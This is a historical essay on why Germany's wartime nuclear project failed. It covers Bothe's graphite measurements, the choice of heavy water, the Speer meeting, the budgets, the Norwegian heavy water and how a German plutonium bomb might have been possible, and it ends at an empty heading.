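The Americans then burned some graphite to test how strongly its ash absorbed neutrons. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the manufacturer National Carbon, had found 0.78 parts per million of boron by weight in a sample from a smaller firm, the Speer Carbon Company. That much boron should have added 1.22 millibarns to the graphite's neutron-capture cross section. Fermi tested the ash in the first days of January 1941 and measured a contribution of only 0.53 millibarns.

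On 17 January, three days before the date on Bothe's report, Szilard suggested to MacPherson that boron oxide had evaporated during the burning, and that perhaps only a third of the boron remained in the ash. MacPherson replied that such a loss would be small for theoretical reasons. MacPherson and Bothe rejected the correct explanation within days of each other. Szilard kept pressing the manufacturers for ways to detect and remove boron, until National Carbon told him it did not want to spend the time the research would take. In a February funding request, he wrote that much purer graphite might prove important, but that beryllium and heavy water looked more promising.

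*Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), a summary by EPJ, the journal that published the reanalysis, describes the two tests as identically pessimistic and says they dissuaded both Bothe and Fermi from using graphite. That overstates the similarity, since Fermi went on to build a long series of graphite piles. MacPherson had also measured the boron in the graphite before Fermi burned it, so Fermi's group could tell that boron was missing from the ash. Bothe had only Schüler's finding of no boron in an earlier sample, so he took the ash's low absorption as evidence that the carbon itself was absorbing the neutrons.

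### Pennsylvania coke and Priority X

The Americans solved their graphite problem with a better raw material. Manufacturers make graphite by heating coke, the solid residue of coal or oil, in an electric furnace. One manufacturer, Speer, had discovered that the petroleum coke from the nearby Kendall refinery in Pennsylvania was exceptionally pure. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists from the pile programme, Norman Hilberry and Samuel Allison, visited the company. At their suggestion, it stopped lining its furnaces with coal-based coke and pitch, which had been contaminating the graphite. The change halved the yield.

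In May 1942 a test pile with the new Speer graphite reached a k of 0.995. With slightly purer graphite, a large enough pile would work. But Speer was a small firm, and the physicists wanted 250 tons by the end of the year. Hilberry told the president of National Carbon that he could obtain Priority X, a rating that took precedence over every other order in American war production. Until then nobody had used a rating above C for graphite. The next morning an official telephoned Hilberry and told him, "you just stopped the entire graphite business."

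Within a week the government had taken over National Carbon's production capacity. The company assigned MacPherson and two colleagues to the work. They raised the peak temperature of the furnaces from 2,400 °C to about 3,000 °C and doubled the heating time. Workers machined the blocks dry, packed them in special paper and had their clothes washed with boron-free soap. In November, a test pile confirmed the quality of the new grade, called AGOT. The last delivery arrived on the day of CP-1's first chain reaction, and Fermi added it to the pile.

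The table compares the graphite grades using corrected figures from Park and colleagues. The last column gives the amount of boron that would capture as many neutrons as all the impurities combined.

| Material | Capture, wartime value (millibarns) | Capture, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities as boron (parts per million by weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens electrographite | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
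| National Carbon, AGS/AGX | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| U.S. Graphite, DCC | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer, from Kendall coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon, AGOT | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 4.9 | 3.2 | 0 |

Even the least pure American graphite that Fermi considered had about half the impurities of the Siemens product. Most of the later improvement came from using Kendall coke, which lowered the neutron capture cross-section by 1.0 millibarn. Hotter furnaces lowered it by another 0.4 millibarn.

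The reason the German graphite was so much dirtier is less certain than some accounts suggest. According to Popp and colleagues and EPJ, German manufacturers worked from coal and American ones from oil. But Siemens had used petroleum coke from America until deliveries stopped in January 1940, and then turned increasingly to coke from coal. Few of the firm's records are available, and Park and colleagues could not establish which coke went into Bothe's blocks. If it was the American petroleum coke, using oil did not by itself guarantee pure graphite. Even the Americans had to find one refinery whose coke was unusually good.

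### When did the army choose heavy water?

If the army chose heavy water before January 1941, Bothe's experiment cannot have been the reason. Historians give several dates:

- Popp and colleagues put the decision in May 1940, but also say that the army based it on Bothe and Jensen's measurement, which was eight months later. Both statements cannot be right.
- Popp and de Klerk place it shortly after Harteck's dry-ice experiment of mid-1940. They add that no document records the decision.
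- *An Early History of Heavy Water* has Bothe finding the absorption of Siemens graphite too high by the summer of 1940. This seems to merge his two experiments. In June 1940 he used a different graphite and was hopeful about the result.
- Reed links the turn to heavy water to Bothe's result of January 1941.
- EPJ says that the project abandoned graphite in 1942, the year of the army's report.

The documents fit a gradual choice of heavy water better than a single decision. The army very probably preferred heavy water from the spring of 1940, when Germany captured the Norwegian plant, but it had not ruled out carbon. Bothe called for a carbon pile on 5 June 1940, and the following January he had more than a tonne of the best German graphite to work with. His result ended the graphite experiments, and the report of February 1942 made the rejection official. Even then, Hanle did not know for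 certain that carbon had been ruled out.

Given this sequence, the Germans may have chosen heavy water for reasons unrelated to Bothe. An article for the American broadcaster PBS calls Bothe's role in the choice a myth and says that the Norwegian plant simply seemed able to supply enough heavy water for the first stage at relatively low cost. According to Popp and colleagues, Germany did not pay for deliveries from occupied countries. They add that the navy, the only branch of the armed forces interested in the project, wanted reactors for ships, where a heavy-water reactor's smaller size would have helped.

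These advantages made heavy water attractive, but they do not explain why the project dropped graphite altogether. Bothe's measurement had given it a reason to think graphite would fail, and the army's report cited his figure.

### Could a graphite pile have worked in Germany?

Lothar Koester, a reactor physicist and former student of Bothe's, was the first to defend the experiment in detail, in *Zum unvollendeten ersten deutschen Kernreaktor 1942/1944* (1980). He called the work perfect of its kind. He also calculated that a reactor with Bothe's graphite was possible, and gave its dimensions.

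Later authors have used this calculation to support opposite conclusions. Popp and de Klerk infer from it that the Germans could have achieved a chain reaction simply by using more graphite, and that they knew enough to realise this. They call the choice of heavy water "not scientifically compelling" and blame it for a delay of two years. Park and colleagues argue that the reactor would have been impractically larger than CP-1, and conclude that graphite was not a real option for Germany.

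Fermi's results support the second reading. His test pile of May 1942 used graphite with a capture cross-section of 4.5 millibarns on the corrected scale, and its k was still slightly below 1 even at infinite size. With Siemens graphite at 7.7 millibarns and the same uranium, k would have been lower. Purer uranium, especially metal, might have raised k just above 1 in a German pile, but with so few neutrons to spare, the pile would have had to be enormous. Koester may well have been right that such a pile was physically possible, but a project with so little metal had little prospect of building one.

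The 2025 reanalysis seems to have changed minds. In *Why Hitler Did Not Have Atomic Bombs* (2021), Popp headed his discussion of the choice of heavy water "A Dubious Decision with Serious Consequences", and Reed had called Bothe's measurement mistaken. In 2026 Popp and colleagues, including Reed, cited the reanalysis and called the measurement "absolutely correct" and the decision for heavy water correct as well. This goes too far, because the value for Siemens graphite was a fifth too high and the value for carbon was more than twice the true one. The army's choice was defensible, but it rested partly on a false belief about carbon.

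Bothe's conclusion discouraged anyone from seeking cleaner graphite. If the project had accepted Hanle's explanation in the spring of 1941, it would have known that carbon could work and that it needed graphite with perhaps a quarter of the boron in the Siemens product. Sugar was a possible source, but Park and colleagues note that coke was the only economical raw material for making graphite by the tonne. German chemists would have had to find a coke as clean as Kendall's or invent a boron-removal method several years early. Nobody looked for cleaner graphite, so it is not known whether a search would have succeeded.

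Park and colleagues also point out that Germany was desperately short of coke, which it needed for steelmaking. This objection is weaker for a single experiment, since CP-1 needed only a few hundred tonnes of graphite, while German shortages of coal and oil ran to tens of millions of tonnes. The scarce things were coke of the right quality and furnaces free to process it. The American programme got both by displacing every other customer of a major manufacturer. In the winter when Hilberry and Allison were visiting Speer Carbon, the German army was questioning whether the uranium work should continue.

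A correct figure for carbon would therefore have given the project a second option, but not the means to use it. Heavy water was a sensible first choice on physical grounds, as the Leipzig result soon confirmed, but relying on it alone was riskier. In 1941 Szilard had also thought heavy water was more promising, but the Americans kept testing graphite and had a working graphite pile 17 months before their first heavy-water pile.

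## Who kept the project small, and why?

The physicists did not begin by asking for a small project. At Farm Hall, on the night of Hiroshima, Bagge recalled that Bothe had stood up at a meeting in Berlin in September 1939 and said, "Gentlemen, it must be done." Hans Geiger had added that even the slightest chance was reason enough. Von Weizsäcker thought half the people there were against it. Their exchange is in German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Bagge dated the meeting to 8 September, but the Max Planck Society Archive's chronology of the project, *Übersichten zum deutschen Uranprojekt*, puts the first meeting of the men he named on 26 September.

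The army now had a group of leading physicists, some of them eager, and had to decide how much to spend on their work.

### The army's chain of command

General Karl Becker, the head of the Army Ordnance Office, had trained as a chemist, held a chair at the Technical University of Berlin and was president of the Reich Research Council. In June 1939, after Flügge's article on the energy in uranium, he called in Schumann, Esau and the physicist Max Planck to discuss it, and when war began he placed the project under the army. He killed himself on 8 April 1940, after the armed forces' High Command had accused his office of failing to supply enough ammunition. His successor, Emil Leeb, later wrote that the High Command had caused the shortage itself with contradictory orders and then made Becker the scapegoat.

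The uranium project was already small when Becker died, and he had helped to make it so. He and Schumann gave the job to Diebner, who held the lowest rank open to an academic in the army's service. Diebner's section had at most ten people, in an office of about 5,000. Above him were the head of the physics group, then Schumann, then Leeb. Becker might have done more with uranium had he lived, but Popp and colleagues say that nobody will ever know what he intended.

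Leeb was a career soldier with no ties to science. In his 1947 memoirs, which Popp and de Klerk describe, he gave the whole research department 13 lines and left uranium out of his list of the office's achievements. He recalled that the office had not expected an atomic bomb during the war "with the available research resources". He worried most that politicians and party men would interfere in technical decisions.

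Schumann's attitude is harder to determine. He spoke of "atomic nonsense", but in February 1942 he gave a talk entitled "Nuclear Physics as a Weapon", and late in the war he was promoting a bomb of his own, which was supposed to use shaped explosive charges to fuse light nuclei. Popp and colleagues consider such a bomb impossible. Schumann seems to have doubted that this group of physicists would produce a nuclear weapon, but he evidently did not reject the idea of such weapons.

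### The summer when nobody asked

Von Weizsäcker's paper on getting an explosive from a pile is dated 17 July 1940, three months after Becker's death and less than four weeks after France signed an armistice. A weapon years away had little appeal to a country that seemed to have almost won. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* says that Germany needed no wonder weapons while its lightning war was succeeding.

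In 1941 von Weizsäcker drafted a patent application for making the new element in a pile, and one of its claims covered releasing the energy explosively, for example in a bomb. The armed forces showed no sign of treating this as urgent, and that same year they called up ten of the physics institute's younger staff, including almost all the doctoral students who worked directly on uranium.

If a German bomb was ever possible, somebody had to decide to build it during this period. Nobody appears to have considered and rejected the proposal. According to PBS, the Army Ordnance Office first asked its scientists in the winter of 1941–42 when it could expect nuclear weapons.

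### December 1941

By early December 1941, the German advance had stalled outside Moscow, the economy was under strain, and Hitler had ordered the armaments effort to become more efficient. On 5 December, Schumann wrote to the directors of the uranium institutes that the work could be justified only "if a certainty exists of attaining an application in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Reed). He wrote this two days before Pearl Harbor, so American entry into the war cannot have prompted it. Popp and de Klerk say the army had to concentrate on projects that would yield results within about nine months.

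No nuclear project in the world could have met that test, and the German one had achieved little even by an easier standard. Its best pile had produced no measurable gain in neutrons. Harteck had just given up on the separation tube, his first method of enriching uranium, because it hardly worked with the only practical uranium gas. On 16 December Schumann met the project's leading members and proposed that the army give up control, and Leeb readily agreed.

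The army's withdrawal was only partial. Diebner kept his experiments at Gottow and much of the administration, and in October 1942 the army gave the physics institute a contract to continue its uranium experiments. The review changed who was responsible for the project more than it changed the work. Mainly, it settled that the army would not enlarge the project.

### A hopeful introduction

In February 1942, with the handover already under way, the army summarized more than two years of work in a report based on about 140 secret papers. The introduction, probably by Diebner, and the conclusion fill about 13 pages, and both include praise for element 94 as an explosive. The 114 pages between them contain no work on element 94, and nothing on how a bomb would function beyond the early ideas of Heisenberg and Müller.

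The plan for future work put an experimental pile first, then a practical machine, mainly to power ships, and left the explosive for last because nobody could yet reliably assess its prospects. The army would therefore not seriously consider a bomb until it had a pile, and it lacked the heavy water to build one. Popp and de Klerk point out that this condition was unnecessary, since the Americans launched their own bomb project before they had a chain reaction. The condition also made the project hard to expand, because officials wanted to see a pile before they would pay for a larger effort, and the existing effort could not afford one.

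On 26 February the army and the Research Council presented the work to guests from the armed forces and the SS. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, declined because he would be away from Berlin. In his lecture, Heisenberg described two routes to an explosive and mentioned that American researchers seemed to be pursuing enrichment "with considerable emphasis". He gave no date, cost or estimate of the labour required, so a general could have left knowing that a bomb was possible in principle but with no idea how long it would take.

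After the lectures, Schumann met privately with Harteck, Geiger, Planck and two others and asked whether more intensive work could still affect the war. The Max Planck Society Archive's chronology records that they discussed this question and how the work could continue without anyone naming an early date. It gives no answer to the first question, but the second shows that by then they wanted to avoid giving a date.

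### The meeting with Speer

The better date for the meeting with the armaments minister is 4 June 1942, which Kant, the Max Planck Society Archive and the historian David Cassidy give. Reed dates it to 6 June. The archive also dates Heisenberg's paper for the occasion to 2 June, which fits the 4 June date.

The meeting took place at Harnack House, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's clubhouse in Berlin, at the invitation of the society's president, Vögler. Speer came with senior officers, including Milch of the air force, Leeb, General Friedrich Fromm and Admiral Karl Witzell, the navy's head of weapons. Heisenberg, Hahn, Harteck and Diebner were among the scientists.

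There are two kinds of evidence for what Heisenberg told them. One is the text of his talk, which the Soviet army seized in Berlin in 1945. Walker (2005) reports in *Eine Waffenschmiede?* that a copy came back from Russian archives in 2004. According to the archive's summary, Heisenberg said that results so far were positive and that no quick route to a uranium weapon existed. He added that the Americans were working hard on the problem, and that atomic energy might suddenly become decisive in a long war with them.

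The other kind of evidence is memory, and nearly all the numbers come from it. The fullest account is Heisenberg's own, in *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*, which the American professor Joseph Ermenc recorded in 1967.

| Estimate | About whom | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A pile by the end of 1942 at the earliest, a bomb by summer 1944 | The Americans | Heisenberg's reply to Milch, as he recalled it in 1967 |
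| Three or four years to a bomb | The Americans | What the scientists believed among themselves, from the same interview |
| About five years to a bomb | Germany | What the scientists could tell the government, from the same interview |
| Two years "for one bomb" | Not stated | Diebner at Farm Hall, August 1945 |

Heisenberg said he had deliberately set the American estimate early so that nobody could accuse the scientists of failing to give a warning. The private estimate proved right. Diebner's remark is ambiguous because he may have meant the time needed to make the material for each bomb once a plant was running.

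If Heisenberg remembered correctly, Speer and his officers heard that the enemy might have a bomb in two years and that Germany would need five. That gap should have prompted questions about what the Americans could do that Germany could not, but none appear in these accounts.

Speer then asked what the scientists needed. Heisenberg confirmed to Ermenc that he and von Weizsäcker had named a sum so low that the officials found it ridiculous. He said they had deliberately asked for only enough for the pile. Speer was not especially stingy. He approved building work, including a bunker at the physics institute for a large pile, and asked for quarterly reports. By his own account, he also offered to build cyclotrons as large as the American ones or larger. Heisenberg declined, saying that Germany lacked experience with them. Popp and de Klerk call this answer nonsensical, since Bothe's colleague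 Wolfgang Gentner had learned the technique in Berkeley and had just got the Paris cyclotron running.

The army had made its choice six months before Speer's meeting with Heisenberg, and Speer only declined to reverse it. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* gives the meeting too much weight by treating it as the decisive session, after which Germany abandoned the idea of a bomb because of Heisenberg's scepticism. Still, Speer was the only person there who could have reversed the army's choice, and he appears to have been willing to spend more than anyone asked him for.

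Anyone who wanted a bomb had another possible patron besides Speer. The postal minister, Wilhelm Ohnesorge, was close to Hitler, took a keen interest in atomic research and paid for von Ardenne's private laboratory in Berlin. His support did not lead to a bomb programme, which suggests that the army's indifference was only part of the reason the project stayed small.

### Were the officials right?

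By the simplest test, the army was right to conclude that a bomb would come too late for the war. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal start in August 1942, and it built on three years of earlier research. Even at the same pace, a German project begun after the Speer meeting would have finished in the summer of 1945, after the surrender. PBS calls the army's conclusion reasonable, and so do Popp and colleagues.

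Popp and colleagues argue in the same article that the authorities never had the means to reach a conclusion, because nobody had given them a feasibility study like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The two judgements are compatible, since a decision can be correct for reasons unknown to the person making it. But how much the officials lacked depends on the material.

They had a fair amount of evidence about uranium-235. The army's report estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kg of explosive. The mass spectrometer, the only proven way of separating the isotopes, yielded micrograms, and even the lower estimate required ten billion of them. Harteck's tube had failed. This was enough to show, without a theory of the bomb, that the work would take many years. American experience supports their pessimism, since enrichment absorbed most of the Manhattan Project's money.

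They had almost no estimates for plutonium. No one had worked out for them how powerful a pile would have to be, how many months it would have to run, or what the chemical plant would involve. Yet plutonium was the only route by which Germany might conceivably have had a bomb in time. When Leeb referred to "available research resources", he was judging what a few dozen physicists could do with laboratory budgets. There is no sign that he ever asked anyone what an industrial effort could do.

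The officials deserve much more credit for 1942, when almost any line of reasoning led to the right answer, than for 1940 and 1941, when the question was still open. A proper study in the summer of 1940 might not have changed Leeb's mind, given his interests and the mood after the fall of France, but it would at least have forced him to make a decision.

### Why nobody wanted to promise

The scientists could have pressed the question themselves, but they had good reason not to. Esau once warned colleagues that careless talk of a bomb could get them locked up until they delivered one. If they had not produced it after two years, he said, "you are lost". At Farm Hall, Bagge said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks on a bomb and failed, "all physicists would have had their heads cut off". Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 the scientists would not have had the "moral courage"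 to ask the government for 120,000 men.

Saying that a bomb was impossible was dangerous, because the people who said so would have to answer for it if the Americans then dropped one. The project also had to look promising enough to keep its members out of the army. The safest thing to tell an official was therefore that a bomb was possible in principle, that it would take longer than the war was likely to last, and that the pile deserved modest support in the meantime. Heisenberg told Speer very nearly this. Because it was also close to the truth, it is hard to say how much fear distorted the estimate. The distortion is easier to see in what he left out, such as what Germany could do with a thousand times the money.

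Most of this testimony dates from after the war, and Esau's warning comes from a book published in 1967. But fear is not a flattering motive, and Bagge and Heisenberg mentioned it to colleagues within hours of hearing about Hiroshima. Heisenberg repeated it to Ermenc 22 years later, saying he did not want to idealise the decision and that they had acted partly "for our personal safety". Fear cannot be the whole explanation, since the V-2 rocket engineers served the same regime and promised a great deal. But they were improving a technology that already worked, while a physicist who promised a bomb in 1942 would have been risking his life on a chain reaction that nobody had yet produced.

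The officials above them had similar reasons for caution. Leeb had his job because his predecessor had quickly risen to the top of the High Command's list of culprits and then killed himself. Popp and de Klerk suggest that Leeb gave up the project so readily because he feared that outsiders would force a bomb programme on his office at the expense of more useful weapons. Speer was wary of Hitler's enthusiasms. According to Heisenberg's account to Ermenc, Speer told *Der Spiegel* that he did not want Hitler to become interested enough to order a huge effort at once. Speer waited about two weeks after the meeting and then mentioned the atomic bomb to Hitler in passing.

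## How small were the resources, and would more have been enough?

Speer approved modest support for a project that was already very small. Popp and de Klerk put its total cost from 1939 to 1945 at about 10 million Reichsmarks. The Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars, and Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2, the ballistic missile the army was developing in the same years.

### Money and people

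The size of the gap between the German and American budgets depends on the exchange rate used. Popp and de Klerk use 5 marks to the dollar, which makes the German budget 2 million dollars, a thousandth of the American one. Popp and colleagues later used 2.5 marks to the dollar, which halves the gap. Germany controlled its currency in these years, so neither rate reliably shows what a mark could buy. The American economy was also about 2.3 times as large as the German one in 1940, so the same sum was a lighter burden for the United States.

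| Comparison | Uranium project | Larger programme | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, at 5 marks to the dollar | $2 million | $2 billion | 1,000 |
| Manhattan Project, at 2.5 marks to the dollar | $4 million | $2 billion | 500 |
| The same, scaled to the size of the German economy | $4 million | $880 million | 220 |
| V-2, in marks | 10 million | 2 billion | 200 |

The comparison with the V-2 is the most useful one, because it needs no exchange rate and involves the same government.

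Ten million marks probably understates what the work cost. The scientists drew their normal salaries from their institutes, and the army paid only for materials and equipment. Norsk Hydro, the Norwegian company that made the heavy water, received no payment for it, according to *An Early History of Heavy Water*. But even if the true cost was three times as high, the Manhattan Project was still more than 70 times larger relative to the size of each country's economy.

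The gap in staff was wider still. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, against fewer than 100 in Germany. Many of the Americans were construction workers, so Los Alamos alone is a fairer comparison. About 2,500 scientists, engineers, machinists and ordnance experts worked there at its peak, still more than 25 times the German total. Many of the Germans worked on the project only part-time. *An Early History of Heavy Water* counts at most 70 scientists, of whom only 40 spent more than half their time on the reactor.

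Popp and de Klerk add that the project had no graduate engineers and only one industrial partner, the Auer company, which refined uranium. They leave out a few suppliers, such as Degussa, which made the uranium metal, and Anschütz, which built Harteck's centrifuges, but no company took on designing and building a plant. In 1941 the army called up ten young physicists, at least a tenth of this small workforce.

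### Heavy water from one factory

Norsk Hydro's plant stood beside a hydroelectric power station at Vemork, near Rjukan, and made hydrogen for fertiliser by passing electricity through water. The current splits ordinary water more readily than heavy water, so heavy water builds up in what is left. The plant was producing about 10 kg of heavy water a month when Germany captured it in 1940, according to Popp and colleagues, but *An Early History of Heavy Water* gives only 20 litres a year. There was no stock to seize because a French intelligence officer had taken all 185 kg away that March.

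German physicists estimated that a reactor would need four to five tonnes of heavy water. Producing five tonnes at 10 kg a month would have taken more than forty years. Harteck and his colleague Hans Suess worked out a faster method, which brings hydrogen gas and water together over a catalyst. Heavy hydrogen collects in the water, which ends up with three or four times as much of it as the gas. The Germans made Norsk Hydro install the equipment at its own expense, and output eventually reached 180 kg a month. At that rate, producing five tonnes would have taken 28 months.

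The plant cannot have run so well for long. Park and his colleagues estimate that Germany had 2,643 litres of heavy water in all for its reactor experiments, or about 2.9 tonnes. That averages only about 70 kg a month over the three and a half years between the plant's capture and its bombing.

Relations with the company were also bad. Hydro's *The heroes of Telemark* recounts that its managers protested when the Germans demanded still more output, and that the Germans arrested the managing director, Bjarne Eriksen, early in 1943 and sent him to a concentration camp. Meanwhile the Allies attacked the supply four times:

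| Date | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1942 | British troops in gliders | Failed, with 41 Allied soldiers dead |
| 28 February 1943 | Norwegian saboteurs | Wrecked the electrolysis cells and destroyed 500 kg of heavy water; nobody was hurt |
| 16 November 1943 | American bombers | Killed many civilians but barely damaged the electrolysis building |
| 20 February 1944 | Saboteurs on a ferry | Sank the last shipment to Germany |

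Science Norway's *Heavy water mission that failed* is the source for the death toll of the first raid. The second raid succeeded partly because the two men who had planned the heavy-water plant, its manager Jomar Brun and the scientist Leif Tronstad, were helping the Allies. Tronstad had fled through Sweden to Britain, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Germans quickly repaired the sabotaged cells. The bombing did little damage but had a greater effect, because the Germans then decided to move the heavy water and its production to Germany.

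These attacks may well have prevented Germany from building a working pile. Park and his colleagues calculate that the project was about 750 litres of heavy water short of what a critical pile needed. At its best rate, the Norwegian plant could have produced that much in less than five months. The project would still have had to put all its material into one tank, which it never did.

Germany could also have built a heavy-water plant of its own. Harteck and the chemist Klaus Clusius proposed one at the end of 1941, but the army preferred Norway because it was cheaper. In 1942 the Americans paid for a plant at Trail, in British Columbia, which cost 2.8 million dollars to build and started production about a year and a half later. By the end of 1945 Canada had produced just over ten tonnes of heavy water. The plant cost the equivalent of 7 to 14 million marks, roughly the German project's entire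 budget for six years but less than 1 per cent of the cost of the V-2.

A German heavy-water plant would have been harder to build than the Canadian one at Trail, which already had a large electrolysis works with 75 megawatts of hydroelectric power and was not being bombed. But on the Canadian timetable, a plant approved at the end of 1941 might have been running by the summer of 1943. When the Germans did try to build one, after losing Norway, they spent the last year of the war in disputes with I. G. Farben over prices and patents. In 1943 Karl-Hermann Geib, a chemist at Leuna, had devised the cheaper process that became standard after the war, but nobody in wartime Germany used it.

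Somewhat more money would probably have been enough for the pile if the army had spent it early on a second source of heavy water. That would have cost far less than an industrial bomb programme.

### Uranium and cyclotrons

The project had less excuse for its shortage of uranium. Nearly all of its supply came from mines around Joachimsthal, which Germany had taken from Czechoslovakia in 1938. Reed reports that Klaus Mayer's group analysed a cube and a plate from the Berlin experiments and traced both to Joachimsthal ore. According to Popp and de Klerk, nobody tried to raise the mines' output.

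Germany had captured far more uranium than this. When it invaded Belgium in May 1940, the mining company Union Minière held concentrates containing 844 tonnes of uranium oxide, and 370 tonnes of that went to Germany during the war. Almost none of it reached the project. Popp and de Klerk say that none did, but Reed lists one experiment, in Berlin in the autumn of 1940, in which the physicist Gottfried von Droste stacked about two tonnes of a seized Belgian uranium compound into a cube 90 cm wide. The compound was probably impure, and he got no notable results.

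The 370 tonnes contained more than 300 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill the American pilot pile at Oak Ridge three times. But a good pile needed metal, and German factories made little of it. Popp and de Klerk give a wartime total of 5 tonnes, while Popp and colleagues give 13.7. Park estimates that a critical pile in heavy water needed 1,500 cubes, or about 3.4 tonnes, so even the lower figure was enough. The higher figure was about a seventh of the Oak Ridge load. Uranium was therefore never the limiting material for a test pile. It would have been for making plutonium, and getting more metal meant building refining capacity, since the ore was already in the country.

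The lack of a cyclotron held back the study of plutonium but not the pile work. Bothe needed six years to finish a cyclotron at Heidelberg, without help from the army. A plan for another at Leipzig produced only paperwork between 1937 and 1944. The postal ministry's cyclotron at Miersdorf, near Berlin, was still unfinished when the war ended.

Bothe's colleague Gentner, who ran the captured cyclotron in Paris, had promised the French physicist Frédéric Joliot not to let anyone use it for military work. Whenever a member of the Uranium Club wanted to use it, a technician made sure that it was out of order. Heisenberg helped prevent the Germans from moving the Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany, which some historians read as deliberate restraint. More money by itself would have fixed little of this, as Heisenberg also turned down Speer's offer to build new cyclotrons.

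### What the army did for rockets

The V-2 rocket is the best evidence that the German state could mobilise for an unproven technology. The Army Ordnance Office ran both the rocket and uranium programmes, and Becker, its head until 1940, had begun the rocket research around 1930. Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943* traces how the army pushed the rocket programme forward. The research centre at Peenemünde opened in May 1937. On 5 September 1939, the army's commander-in-chief declared the rocket work "particularly urgent for national defense", eleven days before the army's first meeting with the uranium physicists.

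The army was building a factory for the missile at a cost of hundreds of millions of marks. In October 1939 Becker wanted it finished by May 1941, which would have taken nine thousand construction workers. The missile did not make its first successful flight until October 1942. Neufeld considers the factory badly conceived, and it may well have been a waste, but it shows the army would pay for production long before anyone had proved that a weapon worked. Yet the same office expected the uranium scientists to produce a working pile before it would consider anything larger.

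The rocket programme also found ways to ease its shortage of skilled people. Walter Dornberger, the officer who ran the programme, relaxed its secrecy in 1939 to bring in university institutes. In late 1941 the army formed a special unit, the Northern Experimental Command, which largely solved the shortage of engineers and craftsmen at Peenemünde. That same year, the physics institute lost most of its students working on uranium to the draft.

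Popp and colleagues use the V-2 to measure what Germany could afford, but they date its formal start to mid-1942 and repeat Speer's account that he began it only after giving up on an atomic bomb. Neufeld's dates contradict this. The army had recruited Wernher von Braun in 1932 and settled the missile's range and payload in 1936, and the first V-2s hit London and Paris in September 1944. The programme took at least eight years, and most of that time went on technical problems. Neufeld estimates that fights over priority delayed it by only a few months, or perhaps longer because too many weapons shared the top rating. The V-2 therefore shows that Germany could spend 2 billion marks on a new weapon, but not that such spending could produce one in three or four years.

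Much of the production relied on forced labour. In 1943 a committee in Speer's ministry recommended using concentration-camp prisoners, and Neufeld finds that Dornberger and the factory's managers willingly agreed. After a British air raid on Peenemünde that August, the Germans moved production into tunnels in central Germany, as part of a camp system called Mittelbau.

Popp and colleagues write that the V-2 programme used some 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers, of whom about 20,000 died. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld puts the deaths in the whole camp system at up to 25,000 and attributes at least 10,000 of them to the V-2, twice the number of people the missile killed on impact.

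### Why a uranium bomb was out of reach

Popp and colleagues used the costs and schedules of the Manhattan Project to work out what a German bomb would have required. They concluded that no realistic increase in resources would have been enough for a uranium bomb.

Enriching uranium at Oak Ridge cost about 1.2 billion dollars. The electromagnetic plant separated the isotopes in large vacuum tanks between magnets, whose coils contained more than 12,000 tons of silver borrowed from the US Treasury. The plant needed 4,800 people just to operate the tanks. A second plant, in one of the largest buildings in the world, pumped uranium gas through metal membranes with millions of tiny holes. Because of problems with the membranes, no gas entered the plant until January 1945. By mid-August, all of Oak Ridge had produced about 70 kg of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb.

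The power supply alone would not have ruled out a German enrichment plant, although Popp and colleagues emphasise how much electricity uranium enrichment took. By the end of the war Oak Ridge was using nearly 1 per cent of American electricity, or up to 2.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That was equal to about 3 per cent of what Germany generated in 1943, which would have been a heavy but not impossible load for a strained economy.

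Time and bombing were harder to overcome. The Americans broke ground for the electromagnetic plant in February 1943 and, even with no air raids, needed two and a half years to get material for one bomb. A German copy would have been far too big to hide or bury.

Germany also had no better method. After Harteck's separation tube failed, he and Groth turned in autumn 1941 to the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects at the wall. It is now the cheapest method, but only after decades of work on materials. Jesse Beams, the American physicist whose design they had adopted, studied their results after the war and concluded that in 1945 they were still far behind where his own group had been in 1943, when the Manhattan Project stopped supporting its work.

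### A few plutonium bombs?

Plutonium was more promising, partly because a bomb needed only about a tenth as much of it. Popp and colleagues consider it barely conceivable that Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive programme by about mid-1940, when news of element 94 arrived. That would have left four years until the Normandy landings. The Allies took five years and four months from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to their first test.

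Popp and colleagues imagine a 100-megawatt pile, moderated with heavy water and built in a cavern. It would have made 0.75 grams of plutonium a day per megawatt, or 75 grams a day in total, and so would have taken 80 days to make the 6 kg needed for one bomb. The chemists would then have had to wait for the fuel's radioactivity to die down before extracting the plutonium.

That estimate assumes that the pile already exists. Germany would also have needed several bombs, and four would have required running the pile at full power for 320 days. To finish by June 1944, the pile would have had to start by July 1943, and in practice some months earlier to leave time for extraction and assembly. In July 1943 the most powerful pile in the world was Fermi's rebuilt one outside Chicago, which had briefly reached 140 kilowatts. Even with the later deadline of December 1944, the German pile would have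 had to be running by February 1944, seven months before the first Hanford pile started in September. A second pile would have shortened the wait but doubled the demand for heavy water and metal.

No heavy-water pile of the period came close to 100 megawatts. The American pile of 1944 ran at 0.3 megawatts. Canadian, British and French scientists designed a 10-megawatt pile that year, and it first ran in July 1947. Even that pile would have needed 800 days to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

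More material alone does not make a pile powerful, because the power it can sustain depends on how fast its cooling system removes heat. The air-cooled pilot pile at Oak Ridge needed larger fans to reach 4 megawatts. In just over a year it produced about 320 grams of plutonium, a twentieth of what a bomb contained.

### Testing the other assumptions

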